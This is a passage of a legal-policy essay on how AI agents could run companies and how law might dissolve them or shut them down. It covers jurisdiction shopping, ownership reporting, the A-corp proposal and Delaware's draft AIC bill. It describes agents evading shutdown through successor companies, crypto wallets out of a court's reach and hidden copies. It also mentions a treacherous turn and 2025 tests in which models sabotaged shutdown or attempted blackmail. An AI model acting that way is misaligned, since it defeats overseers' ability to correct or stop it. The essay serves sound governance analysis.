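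An agent that needs a company may prefer to get a new one. LoPucki argues, for four connected reasons, that it could do so and that governments would struggle to prevent it.

Software can lawfully control a company in most places. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, from Germany to the Cayman Islands. All eight required a company to have an owner from the start but allowed that owner to be another company. Five also required a human representative. LoPucki concluded that only Switzerland and China gave that person real independence. Elsewhere, the representative could be an employee who followed the software's instructions.

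Second, a company can migrate by merging into one formed elsewhere, converting into a foreign company where the law allows it, or selling its assets to a new one. It doesn't have to move its offices or servers to do any of these. Six of the eight jurisdictions let companies both enter and leave by at least one of these methods, while Japan and China allowed neither. This matters because only the jurisdiction where a company was formed can dissolve it. If an agent's company left Delaware, anyone trying to dissolve it would have to persuade the authorities in its new home to start again.

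Third, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Nearly half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent didn't ask for any. LoPucki also filed a 2016 tax report in Delaware for a test corporation without naming a director, although the law required it. The state took the payment and still listed the corporation as being in good standing the following August.

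States and countries compete for registration fees, so a state that banned control by software would lose business to one that didn't. LoPucki expects this competition to lead to "no meaningful regulation at all", and thinks a ban would work only if nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

LoPucki predicts that such companies would be most successful in crime, because software can't be imprisoned and the risk of capture wouldn't deter it. One AI-run business that has attracted attention is a shop in San Francisco, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because a criminal business would try to avoid attention.

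### Bayern's calmer view

Bayern is less worried. LoPucki quotes Bayern as saying that legislatures that dislike the possibility "can easily amend the LLC acts". Regulators and creditors also keep their usual powers over an AI-run company, so on this view the law should judge it by what it does, as it would any other company.

LoPucki replies that Bayern never explains what the amendment would say, and that most founders would respond to it by forming their companies elsewhere. Another of Bayern's own observations supports this. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, because "it can be granted by anyone who already has it". An AI-run company can form a second company, which can form a third, so closing them one at a time may never eliminate them all.

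LoPucki is more persuasive about company law than about the law as a whole. When a company changes its legal home, its customers, bank and suppliers remain subject to the laws of the places where they are. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize local assets, and that a US state can, within constitutional limits, set conditions on companies from elsewhere that want to do business there. States have generally chosen not to use this power to regulate who controls those companies, but they could if AI-run companies started to cause serious harm.

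A company doesn't necessarily escape its old debts by changing its name or form either. In *Sarcuni*, nobody disputed that the Ooki DAO was the direct successor of the bZx DAO, and the plaintiffs sued both. Courts can also hold a new company liable for an old one's debts if the new company is a "mere continuation" of the same business. They often look for the same owners and managers in both, which would be hard to show for companies with no human owners. Evidence that the same agent ran both would be a sensible substitute, but a court would have to extend the doctrine to accept it.

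### The rise and retreat of ownership reporting

LoPucki thought the best way to detect AI-run companies was to make every company name its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. A company with no such human would have to admit this or lie. It would usually lie by paying someone to pose as the owner. LoPucki cites investigators who found that these front men usually confess when the police confront them.

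Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, although in 2018 LoPucki had cited an estimate that an earlier version of the bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. From January 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Because the law was federal, a founder couldn't avoid it by choosing a different state.

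The requirement lasted little more than a year for most companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies that register to do business in the country. Those companies no longer had to report owners who were US persons.

This history supports both Bayern and LoPucki. Congress did what Bayern said legislatures could do, despite long odds. LoPucki was right that the reform would be fragile, although the retreat happened because the federal executive narrowed its own rule, not because states competed with each other.

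The original law would not have caught every AI-run company. The government didn't routinely check whether the people named in the reports controlled the companies, and the database wasn't public. But a bank or an investigator would have had a name to start with. A company formed in Delaware no longer has to tell the Treasury if it has no human owner.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering the AI agents instead. Each agent would be linked to one or more identified legal persons, and organizations would deal only with registered agents. An unregistered agent would then be conspicuous whatever company it used. But a legal person can be a company with no human behind it, the same problem that defeated ownership reporting, so the registry would need to trace the chain of ownership to a human.

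### New places to register

Several places have written company laws for DAOs. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation of about 40,000 people, amended its law on non-profit entities in 2021 so that DAOs could register, and passed a separate DAO statute the next year. Under LoPucki's theory, this would be an example of the race, with a small country offering a new kind of company in the hope of earning fees from it.

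Blaszczyk disagrees in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, which compares the DAO laws of Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont with ordinary LLC law. Blaszczyk concludes that the special forms are stricter because they require public statements and particular kinds of software, which an ordinary LLC doesn't need. States therefore can't use them to win a race to the bottom. Blaszczyk adds that some DAOs would rather not register at all because they believe no government could enforce the law against them.

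LoPucki thinks competition will produce a company form that places no limits on software, while Blaszczyk thinks the ordinary LLC has been close to that for years. Either way, an agent whose company is closed has plenty of others available. Delaware's draft bill for AI companies fits Blaszczyk's account, since its requirements would be much heavier than those in the state's LLC statute.

Argentina may go further by allowing non-human corporations. The Paul, Weiss law firm podcast *The Personhood Predicament* reported in June 2026 that President Milei had set out the proposal in a *Financial Times* article titled "Argentina invites AI to free itself". The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal status for such companies could give AI a "master key" to financial and political systems. Milei's idea was still only a proposal at that point, so it was too early to say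 whether anyone would have the power to close an Argentine AI company, or on what grounds.

Foreign recognition would not guarantee that a company could do business in the US. An Argentine company run by AI might be able to register in an American state, because states require little more from foreign companies than a registered agent and a fee. A US bank could still refuse to open an account for the company if it couldn't name a human as the customer.

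Some American states have moved in the opposite direction, with Idaho in 2022, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026 passing laws against treating AI as a legal person. But an agent that controls an LLC doesn't need to be a legal person, because the LLC already is one, and Idaho's law expressly leaves companies' status alone. Katherine Forrest, one of the podcast's hosts, points out that a company whose only asset was an AI model might let the model act through it despite such a ban.

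Scott Caravello, the other host, adds that if a court shuts down an AI agent that caused harm, its company could start a new agent to take its place. Since an agent can also outlive its company, an order against only one of them could leave the other operating.

### Alpha and Beta

Suppose a Delaware court cancels both Alpha and Beta over the sale of computer parts that didn't exist. A receiver has taken the $300,000 from the bank, but nobody has found the keys to the $1.2 million wallet, and a copy of the agent is still running.

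If the agent continues without a company, it can spend the cryptocurrency and sell to anyone willing to pay in it. It can't sue a customer who doesn't pay, and any supplier that checks will find that the companies named on its accounts no longer exist. The defrauded buyers would have no company left to sue except through the receiver. The partnership theory from *Sarcuni* wouldn't help them, because there are no human token holders. Under Fagan's proposal, a hunter who captured the agent would own it but would have only one copy.

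Suppose a third company, Gamma LLC, appears in another state and sells computer parts using the same software. Delaware's courts can't dissolve it. The buyers could ask a court in the new state to treat Gamma as a continuation of Beta, but first they would have to connect the two. Neither state's register would show the connection, and since March 2025 companies like Gamma haven't had to report their owners to FinCEN.

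An injunction might reach Gamma sooner. If the original order covered everyone acting in concert with Alpha and Beta, and Gamma had notice of it, a court could enforce it against Gamma without dissolving any company. Gamma's bank and cloud host could also be given notice of the order. If they were in the United States, they would have good reason to act on it even if it was still unclear whether they had to.

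## Whether the threat of dissolution would influence an agent

Courts dissolve few companies. Company law mostly works by deterrence, because the people who run a company know what they could lose by breaking the law. The same threat could influence an AI agent, even one that feels no fear, if losing its company would make its goals harder to reach and it took that into account when choosing what to do.

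### How the threat works on human managers

Economists usually explain deterrence by comparing gains with expected losses, an approach associated with Gary Becker. Breaking the law is worthwhile when G > p × L, where G is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and L is the loss from punishment. In a company, owners can lose their investment, and managers can lose their pay, jobs and reputations, or go to prison for serious crimes.

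Corporate law tries to make the people who take a company's decisions bear the loss. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that directors who deliberately cause a corporation to break the law violate a duty of good faith, and that directors must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company. The law can also bar people who break certain laws from running some companies. Dissolution backs up these personal duties, as a remedy the paper calls "extreme". An LLC's operating agreement can remove many of the duties, so its managers may feel less pressure to begin with.

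Most of this account applies only to humans. An AI agent draws no salary, has no career to ruin and can't go to prison. A court could forbid it to manage companies, but to enforce the ban it would have to recognize the agent if it came back under another name. The threat of losing money still applies, because a court can take a company's assets whoever runs it. The threat to reputation applies in part, since reviews and credit terms attach to the company, but an agent can escape a bad reputation by changing companies.

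Suppose the agent that runs Alpha and Beta is deciding whether to take $600,000 for computer parts it doesn't have, and puts the chance of punishment at 25 percent. The two companies own $1.5 million. If a court could take all of that and the proceeds, the agent's expected loss would be a quarter of $2.1 million, or $525,000, so the fraud would still pay. If the agent moved the proceeds to the cryptocurrency wallet and no court could get the keys, it could lose only the $300,000 in the bank, so the fraud would pay even if punishment were certain. A human manager would also have to consider years in prison, a loss that doesn't depend on how much the company owns.

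These figures leave out future profits. Dissolution would end Beta's business as well as take its money, and the agent might have expected to earn far more than $600,000 from the business. This loss would matter less if the agent could earn the same profits through another company.

### How rarely the threat ends a large company

A criminal case seldom destroys a large company, even one run by humans. The best-known exception is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction for obstructing an investigation into the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm was left. Lawyers came to call a criminal charge a "corporate death penalty", and prosecutors became more willing to settle with large companies because they feared causing another collapse.

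In a 2013 article, *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff traced what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Markoff found none that failed because of its conviction.

The finding is about convictions, which are more common than petitions for dissolution, and prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail. An AI-run LLC would also resemble a small private business more than a public corporation. Still, the study suggests that fear of the company being destroyed does little to restrain the managers of large firms. They have more reason to worry about losing their own jobs and liberty, and those deterrents disappear when an agent replaces them. Some scholars whom O’Keefe and colleagues cite want courts to dissolve criminal companies more often. That would raise the probability of punishment, but it would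 deter an agent only if the agent had a reason to keep its company.

### Why an agent might treat its company as disposable

LoPucki argues that companies controlled by algorithms would be "impossible to punish". The algorithms can "replicate themselves without ego and sacrifice themselves without motive", so an agent could run a risky scheme through a company it expected to lose.

Copying makes an AI agent even harder to deter, because punishment has to reach whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. To deter them, the law must punish both.

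Alpha and Beta resemble the cooperating twins, because one agent runs both. If a court cancelled Beta, the agent would lose what Beta owned and could have earned, but it could pursue the same goals through Alpha. In most cases, a court would have much more trouble telling which AIs belong together. Two copies of one model can have different instructions and work against each other, and models from rival developers can work toward the same goal. An agent can also replace its model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing original remains. Some copies exist only for a single task.

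Researchers still have limited ability to read a model's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up, so they mostly infer them from its behavior. Arbel and colleagues point out that two copies might behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

A replacement company is also cheap. In Delaware it costs a filing fee, a registered agent's fee and a small annual tax, and an AI agent may be able to move its business into the new company before a court acts. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding a company for every copy would cost money and make a business harder to run, which is why AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. A new company also lacks a credit history. These drawbacks would matter to an agent that runs a shop with a lease and regular suppliers, but very little to one that sells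 digital files to strangers for cryptocurrency.

### Giving agents something to lose

Arbel and colleagues think the law can influence agents if it first gives them assets to protect. They propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an LLC, it would be a legal person. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

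The AIs would use digital keys to run an A-corp. The owner would give one AI, the manager, a secret key with full authority over the company. The manager could then issue narrower credentials to other AIs. One copy might be able to spend up to $100, while another could inspect a computer network's settings but not change them. Banks and suppliers would check each credential against a public registry before doing business with the AI that presented it.

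Anything an AI did with an A-corp's credential would count as the A-corp's own act, so courts would no longer have to work out which copy did what. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't blame a rogue copy, because the copy would have no separate legal identity.

This would connect each action to a company and its human owner, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, meaning a division of AIs into lasting units that each pursue a consistent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the AIs it is meant to influence. They expect A-corps to produce these units without anyone having to inspect the software. Their argument runs as follows:

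1. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal. Above all, it needs computing power, without which it can't run.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and a court can take them if the A-corp breaks the law.
3. If the manager gives full authority to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the resources on its own projects or do something that gets the A-corp sued.
4. A competent manager will therefore share full authority only with AIs whose goals it has good reason to think match its own. Others will get narrow permissions.
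5. A-corps whose managers misjudge this will run out of money. The survivors will mostly behave like single agents with consistent goals.

In one example, a copy of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, holds an A-corp's main key and has been instructed to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first copy can't tell whether the second will cooperate, so it only lets the second copy research taxis to the airport. If that goes well, it can give the second copy more authority.

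The incentive to guard the key is convincing, because human companies restrict access to their bank accounts for the same reason. The market's role in the last step is less reassuring, because competition removes companies that waste money, and a well-organized fraud may waste very little. Competition would favor law-abiding A-corps only if courts caught the others often enough to make crime unprofitable. This selection would also take time, and failures meanwhile could hurt customers and strangers.

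### The owner's share of the risk

An A-corp's owners would have limited liability unless a court pierced the veil on the usual grounds. An owner who told the agent to do something illegal, or who negligently built a harmful system, would be directly liable.

Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for keeping limited liability. The threat of a lawsuit won't change the behavior of a human who had no practical way to prevent the harm, and limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. They are willing to change the rule if it proves too lenient, even by making owners liable for all of an A-corp's debts.

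Requiring a human owner supplies much of what Alpha and Beta lack, because the owner has savings to lose and may be able to switch the agent off. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a similar arrangement using existing types of company. An AI would run a limited-purpose operating company under a human-controlled holding company, so that humans could reverse the arrangement. A trial using limited companies in the European Union is in preparation.

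But part of the agent's incentive is weaker when a human owns the company. The owner can pay out all the profits as dividends and close the business even if the agent has behaved well. An agent that expects this has less reason to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on the AIs' own goals.

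They also call dissolving an A-corp "genuine shutdown", even if copies of the model survive. In their view, a stored copy with no money to run on is like DNA in a test tube. This definition is useful because anyone can check whether a company still exists, while an agent's death is hard to define. But the definition covers only the company's legal existence, not the running software.

The definition would come closer to the practical meaning of shutdown if nobody sold computing power to an agent without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues therefore want registration to eventually become compulsory. Agents that take significant actions would have to present valid credentials, and businesses would have to check those credentials, much as banks check customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. They argue that voluntary registration wouldn't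 be enough, because some sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle causes an accident.

### What the proposal assumes about goals

An agent will protect a company only if it has goals that outlast its current task. If a founder tells an agent to raise as much money as it can by Friday, losing the company on Saturday would not affect that goal, so the threat of dissolution would not deter the agent from selling computer parts that it doesn't have. An agent told to run a profitable shop for ten years would fail to achieve most of its goal if a court dissolved the shop's company in the first month.

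Long-term goals aren't enough to make the threat of dissolution effective if the agent can achieve them in one illegal step. An agent that needs $5 million to finish a project could steal the money, complete the project and have no further use for the company. AI safety researchers also worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp might let such an AI build up money lawfully in the meantime.

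Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with harmful goals would look for resources anyway, and that officials can monitor and confiscate what an A-corp owns more easily than what an AI hides. They add that a legal way to earn money makes lawbreaking less attractive, and that other A-corps would profit from an orderly economy and might help to stop one that threatened it. This is a good reply for agents whose best option is to keep trading, but it is weaker for an agent that expects to win outright, since that agent would then no longer need a company or the courts.

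The proposal can accommodate both copies that share goals and copies that compete, as long as they are in the same A-corp. If an agent spread copies with shared goals across ten A-corps, it could risk one and keep the other nine. A court would have to connect all ten before it could threaten everything the agent stood to lose. Public ownership records would help the court connect them if one human owned all ten.

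Experiments give only indirect evidence. In 2025 tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues have also built an online simulation in which models change their behavior as legal penalties change. These results suggest that a threat in a prompt can affect what a model does. But an agent that resists a shutdown command might be indifferent to whether an LLC is cancelled, particularly if its server would keep running. The tests also don't show how an agent would weigh a real penalty that might arrive months later, or whether it would obey the law or hide its violations better.

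### The case for AI property rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, had already argued more broadly for giving AIs economic rights. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) models humans and a highly capable AI with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI without rights gains little from restraint, because humans can switch it off or take whatever it produces.

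Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm would give humans and AIs a reason not to attack each other. They could make many small trades, and an attack would sacrifice the profits from all the later ones. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right against needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would achieve this, because it wouldn't let an AI trade. The A-corp applies a version of their proposal by giving the rights to a company that AIs run and humans own.

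Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh, who also concluded in 2025 that treating AI agents as legal persons would require them to have assets "capable of being seized by a court".

The argument depends on trade staying worthwhile for both sides. An AI that could do everything more cheaply than humans might still trade with them, as rich countries trade with poor ones, but it would stop if it could take what they had. The AI would also have to believe that its property rights would last, but a legislature that grants them can repeal them after the next election.

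Property rights for agents conflict with a general power to shut them down. A threat to confiscate an agent's property works best if an agent that obeys the law can expect to keep it. If officials could stop any agent whenever they were worried about it, obeying the law would give an agent much less security. A government might give up that power over agents that run shops but keep it over agents that could do catastrophic damage.

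An agent with more to lose can also do more. A court's threat to take $1.5 million from Alpha and Beta is stronger than a threat to take $1,500, but the larger sum also pays for more servers, lawyers and human helpers. Arbel and colleagues consider the danger of A-corps controlling much of the economy. They answer that governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money, limit the size of those without a record of trustworthy behavior, and keep AIs out of critical industries.

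### Building obedience into the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when an owner orders it or the crime would be profitable. Such an agent's obedience would not depend only on what it stands to lose. The laws they have in mind include the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They don't insist on obedience to every minor rule, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risks when the law is unclear.

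They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it. A henchman resembles the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of its penalties. It does not fear personal liability and avoids crimes mainly to keep its owner out of trouble. The agent that runs Alpha and Beta has no owner to protect, so it would lack even this reason to avoid crimes.

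The A-corp is designed for agents that may behave like Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid penalties, and is meant to set the right penalties for them. Law-following AI is an attempt to avoid building such agents. If it worked, it would restrain even an agent that penalties would not deter, such as one that expects its company to close soon.

Placing a legal duty directly on AI agents wouldn't require giving them any property. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the law already protects children and people in comas while imposing fewer duties on them than on most adults. They argue that it could also impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they write, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Such a duty could apply to the agent itself, so it could continue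 after the state had cancelled the agent's company.

Many crimes require intent, which makes it difficult to convict a company that no human runs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its reasoning and its repeated behavior, much as they might for a corporation. Legislators could instead write separate offenses for AIs, based on what the agent did and what a reasonable person with the same information would have expected to happen. Beta's sale of nonexistent parts could then be an offense without any finding about the agent's state of mind.

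Penalties after the event would still have a role, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt they are enough. Agents may hide their actions, victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and a company may have too little money to pay. They would therefore require some agents to pass a test of law-following before anyone could use them, starting with agents that do government work that could endanger people's lives or freedom. They are unsure how far to extend this requirement to private businesses, because a licensing system could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A milder measure would let people cancel unfavorable contracts that a henchman had persuaded them to sign.

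The main weakness is that developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow the law, or any other instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues note that existing training methods often fail in leading models. An agent that faithfully does what its owner wants will also break the law if its owner wants it to. Even careful developers can't control what others do with a model once anyone can download it. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of an OpenAI model from which users have removed most of the safeguards.

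Company law has no way to recover assets that only the agent can reach, but a reliably law-following agent would hand them over if ordered to. If a court dissolved Alpha and ordered the agent to give the wallet keys to a trustee, the agent would comply, giving the trustee access to the $1.2 million. Before that, it could lawfully oppose the petition and appeal against the judgment. Unless the order forbade it, the agent could also form a new company the next day and continue operating. A founder who wants the agent to stop when its company is dissolved would have to instruct it separately.

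## Statutes that try to build in a shutdown

Under Delaware's draft bill for artificial intelligence companies (AICs), whoever puts an AI agent in charge of a company would have to swear in advance that they can terminate the agent. State officials could also dissolve the company without going to court. Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and an Ohio bill would go further by barring AI from managing companies.

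The Delaware draft, dated June 2, 2026, would create the AIC and confine it to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses test something new while exempt from some rules. The idea came from a state advisory body, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), which formed a subcommittee on the sandbox after the legislature passed a resolution. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez set up a separate group to work out a structure.

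### An owner whom the state can name

A founder can leave an ordinary LLC without members, or leave two LLCs that own each other. The Delaware General Assembly draft blocks the simplest version of each arrangement:

- An AIC has exactly one member, and its public certificate of formation names that member. An ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate doesn't have to name anyone who owns it.
- One AIC can't be the member of another.
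- A member can transfer only its whole interest, and the transfer takes effect only when the public certificate names the new member. Any other transfer is void.
- An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member. There is no 90-day period in which to find a replacement, and the operating agreement can't change the rule.

The draft also lists the events that end a person's membership, including death, bankruptcy and, for a company, dissolution. Resignation isn't on the list, so a founder could not simply withdraw, which is the last of Bayern's four steps.

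These rules apply only to the AIC itself, and its member can be an LLC. In the sandbox, the member would always be a company or other organization. The draft's general rules let an individual own an AIC, but only an "entity" can apply to the sandbox, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. A human could therefore own an AIC in the sandbox only through a company, which might itself be an LLC that needs no human.

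Suppose a founder forms Delta LLC with an operating agreement that defers to an AI agent. Delta enters the sandbox and forms an AIC called Echo, which the same agent manages. Delta then admits Echo as a member, and the founder withdraws from Delta, leaving each company as the other's only member. The ban on one AIC owning another doesn't apply, because Delta is an ordinary LLC. Echo's public certificate still accurately names Delta, and everything the founder told the state when Delta applied may have been true at the time.

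The draft requires an applicant to name an individual as its point of contact, and the AIC's registered agent must have contact details for a "member representative", who must also be a living person. But Delta could hire someone for both roles, and the draft gives neither role any power over the AI agent.

The committee that would run the sandbox could fix this without new legislation, because the draft lets it add conditions for applicants and grounds for expelling them. It could require that a named human control the member throughout the trial and that the company report any change. This rule would do more against an ownerless company than the ban on AICs owning each other, which a founder can avoid by forming one LLC.

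### Dissolution without a member's consent

Under Delaware's main provision on court-ordered dissolution of LLCs, only members and managers can apply, and they must show that the business can't reasonably continue under its operating agreement. The AIC draft would let a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General ask the Court of Chancery for dissolution "for cause". Cause includes having no AI agent for 30 days, having too little capital, acting outside the company's stated purpose, and acting unlawfully. An operating agreement can't remove these grounds.

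This would fill the largest gap in the ordinary law. Bankruptcy law doesn't let creditors act against an agent that pays every bill on time, but a creditor of an AIC could seek dissolution if the company's capital fell too low, even before it missed a payment. The draft doesn't define "creditor", so a customer with a disputed fraud claim might still have to win a judgment first. A competitor or a worried neighbor could only complain to officials, who might not act.

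The draft would also make it easier for officials to prove knowledge and intent against a company with no humans in it. It presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC sold computer parts it didn't have, its lawyer would have little success arguing that nobody at the company meant to deceive the buyers.

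The state could act even faster through the sandbox's administrator, who would be the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary chooses. The administrator could immediately suspend or expel a participant and order its AIC to dissolve, without asking a judge. The administrator would need only "reasonable grounds" to believe that the participant had committed misconduct or was about to. Misconduct ranges from crimes and deceptive trade practices to anything "contrary to public policy". By comparison, Delaware's agreed judgment against the Backpage companies took about seven months.

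The draft's dissolution provisions go further than the summary in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which mentions only a request to the Court of Chancery.

The administrator's power is limited because it depends on what the "sandbox participant" has done, and the participant is the AIC's member, not the AIC or its agent. If the agent started defrauding suppliers without the member's knowledge, the member could argue that it had not engaged in the fraud. Officials would reply that the member chose the agent and is responsible for the test, and a court or committee would probably accept this. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "or its AIC".

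The participant could appeal to the sandbox committee, and the administrator could put the order on hold during the appeal. The Secretary of State chairs that committee and appoints two of its ten voting members, so the official who issued an order might preside over the appeal. The draft rules out any further appeal. That lets the state act quickly, but a participant could argue that the state had taken away its business without a fair hearing.

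A member could normally dissolve its own AIC whenever it wanted. But the draft protects only two of its four grounds for dissolution from changes in the operating agreement: having no member, and a court order. A founder could apparently write an agreement that made the member wait a year, or get an outsider's consent, before dissolving the company. This looks like a mistake in a bill meant to keep an owner in control of an agent, though lawyers would call it a drafting choice, since lenders often want such limits.

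### Winding up an AIC

The draft makes the AIC's member, not the agent that managed it, responsible for winding it up. If there is no member, the last member's legal representative "may" do it, but nobody has to. The Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver for cause, and the draft doesn't restrict who may ask for one. By contrast, a creditor of an ordinary LLC that is winding up can't apply for a liquidating trustee.

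A dissolved AIC could continue to trade for "a reasonable time" if that would get a better price for its assets. The draft doesn't define this period or require the agent to stop in the meantime, so the member could leave the agent in charge of daily business while looking for a buyer. This makes sense when an AIC dissolves because its owner has gone bankrupt, but much less sense when the administrator has dissolved it because the agent was deceiving people. The draft could distinguish the two cases by letting a company dissolved for misconduct keep trading only if a receiver is in control.

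Delta and Echo show why the choice of liquidator matters. If the administrator dissolved Echo, its member, Delta, would have to wind it up, and the agent runs Delta. Somebody would need to ask the court for a receiver before the agent moved Echo's money.

Unlike Delaware's LLC statute, the draft has no procedure for revoking a dissolution or reviving a cancelled AIC. An AI agent could use either procedure to rescue an LLC. But the draft also lacks the LLC statute's fastest trigger for shutdown, the 30-day deadline for replacing a registered agent who resigns. An AIC's registered agent could resign only by naming a successor, and no provision would automatically cancel an AIC for lacking a registered agent.

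### Limited liability in exchange for capital

The draft would let an AIC's owner keep limited liability, on conditions meant to ensure that the company can pay for the harm it does. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it passes all of these tests:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets.
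5. It holds at least that minimum in cash or something close to it.

The last test would affect a company that kept its money where only the agent could reach it. The draft counts as cash both dollars in a bank account and very short-term securities that convert to a known amount of money. Bitcoin in the agent's wallet would almost certainly not count. An AIC with $1.2 million in such a wallet and no bank balance would fail the test, and a creditor could ask the court to dissolve it. The rule therefore keeps some of the money where a court can freeze it, although the draft lets the Secretary decide how much.

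If the AIC had adequate capital when its agent caused harm, a court could not hold the member liable merely because the AIC was the member's "instrumentality", a common label in veil-piercing cases. The court also could not treat the agent's acts as the member's own under agency law. If the AIC had too little capital, the plaintiff could make both arguments but would still have to persuade the court. Summaries that describe an underfunded AIC's owner as liable therefore overstate this part of the text.

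The member is liable, regardless of how much capital the company has, if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. This second rule gives an owner a reason to watch the agent, because a judge could consider what the owner should have noticed. Ordinary veil-piercing, by contrast, can reward a founder for giving up control.

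The largest uncertainty concerns the member's duty to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", which has attracted less attention than the liability shield. A creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $100,000, and an AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts. One of its battery chargers then burns down a warehouse, and the warehouse's owner wins an $800,000 judgment. The AIC now needs assets of more than $900,000 to be adequately capitalized. Read literally, the draft would make the member pay in over $750,000, which is most of the judgment.

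If that reading is right, the AIC's owner would have far less protection than the owner of an LLC. But another section protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which section prevails, and the bill's sponsors should settle the question before anyone applies. Spotlight Delaware reported that Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, said that testing with a liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part. An unlimited duty to contribute more money would remove most of that incentive. It would also address many critics' objection that the shield is too generous.

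The draft doesn't require liability insurance. Insurance could pay a large claim without exposing the owner to unlimited liability, and an insurer would have its own reason to ask how quickly someone could stop the agent.

### Terminating the agent

Delaware's LLC statute does not require anyone to be able to stop the software that runs a company. The AIC draft would require an applicant to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials suspend or expel it. The application would also have to describe emergency measures that would promptly stop unauthorized activity. The sandbox committee would have to decide whether the applicant had a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" the project.

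This is the draft's most useful idea for shutting down an agent because it connects the company's legal status to the running software, but it is also the least developed. The draft never defines "terminate", which could mean cancelling one login, switching off one server, or deleting every copy of the agent, its memory and its keys. An applicant that used an AI company's model might honestly swear that it could end its subscription, even if the agent had already copied its instructions and wallet keys to another host.

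The draft includes no procedure for verifying a termination. Officials could audit a participant's records, which the participant would have to keep for two years after leaving the sandbox. These records would include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output, so investigators would have much better evidence than they could expect from an ordinary LLC. But records of what an agent did on known servers can't prove that no copy is running on an unknown one. The draft also doesn't require a trial shutdown before the agent starts work.

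The draft requires a participant to stop offering its service when the test ends and to swear that it can terminate the agent, but it doesn't require the participant to do so. A participant could close Echo's business and put the same agent to work in an ordinary LLC the next day. Often that would be harmless, since a company might have good reasons to reuse software that behaved well. But after an expulsion for fraud, the committee would presumably want the agent itself to stop, and it would need a rule requiring that.

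A stronger requirement might have four parts. The applicant would list every host, model supplier and wallet the agent can use. A human would hold a second copy of the wallet keys. Before admission, an official would order a halt without warning and time how long the agent took to stop. After a real termination, each host and supplier would confirm in writing that it had closed the agent's account. These steps would not rule out a hidden copy of the agent, but the test would identify an applicant whose off switch did not work.

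### A trial that ends before some of its remedies begin

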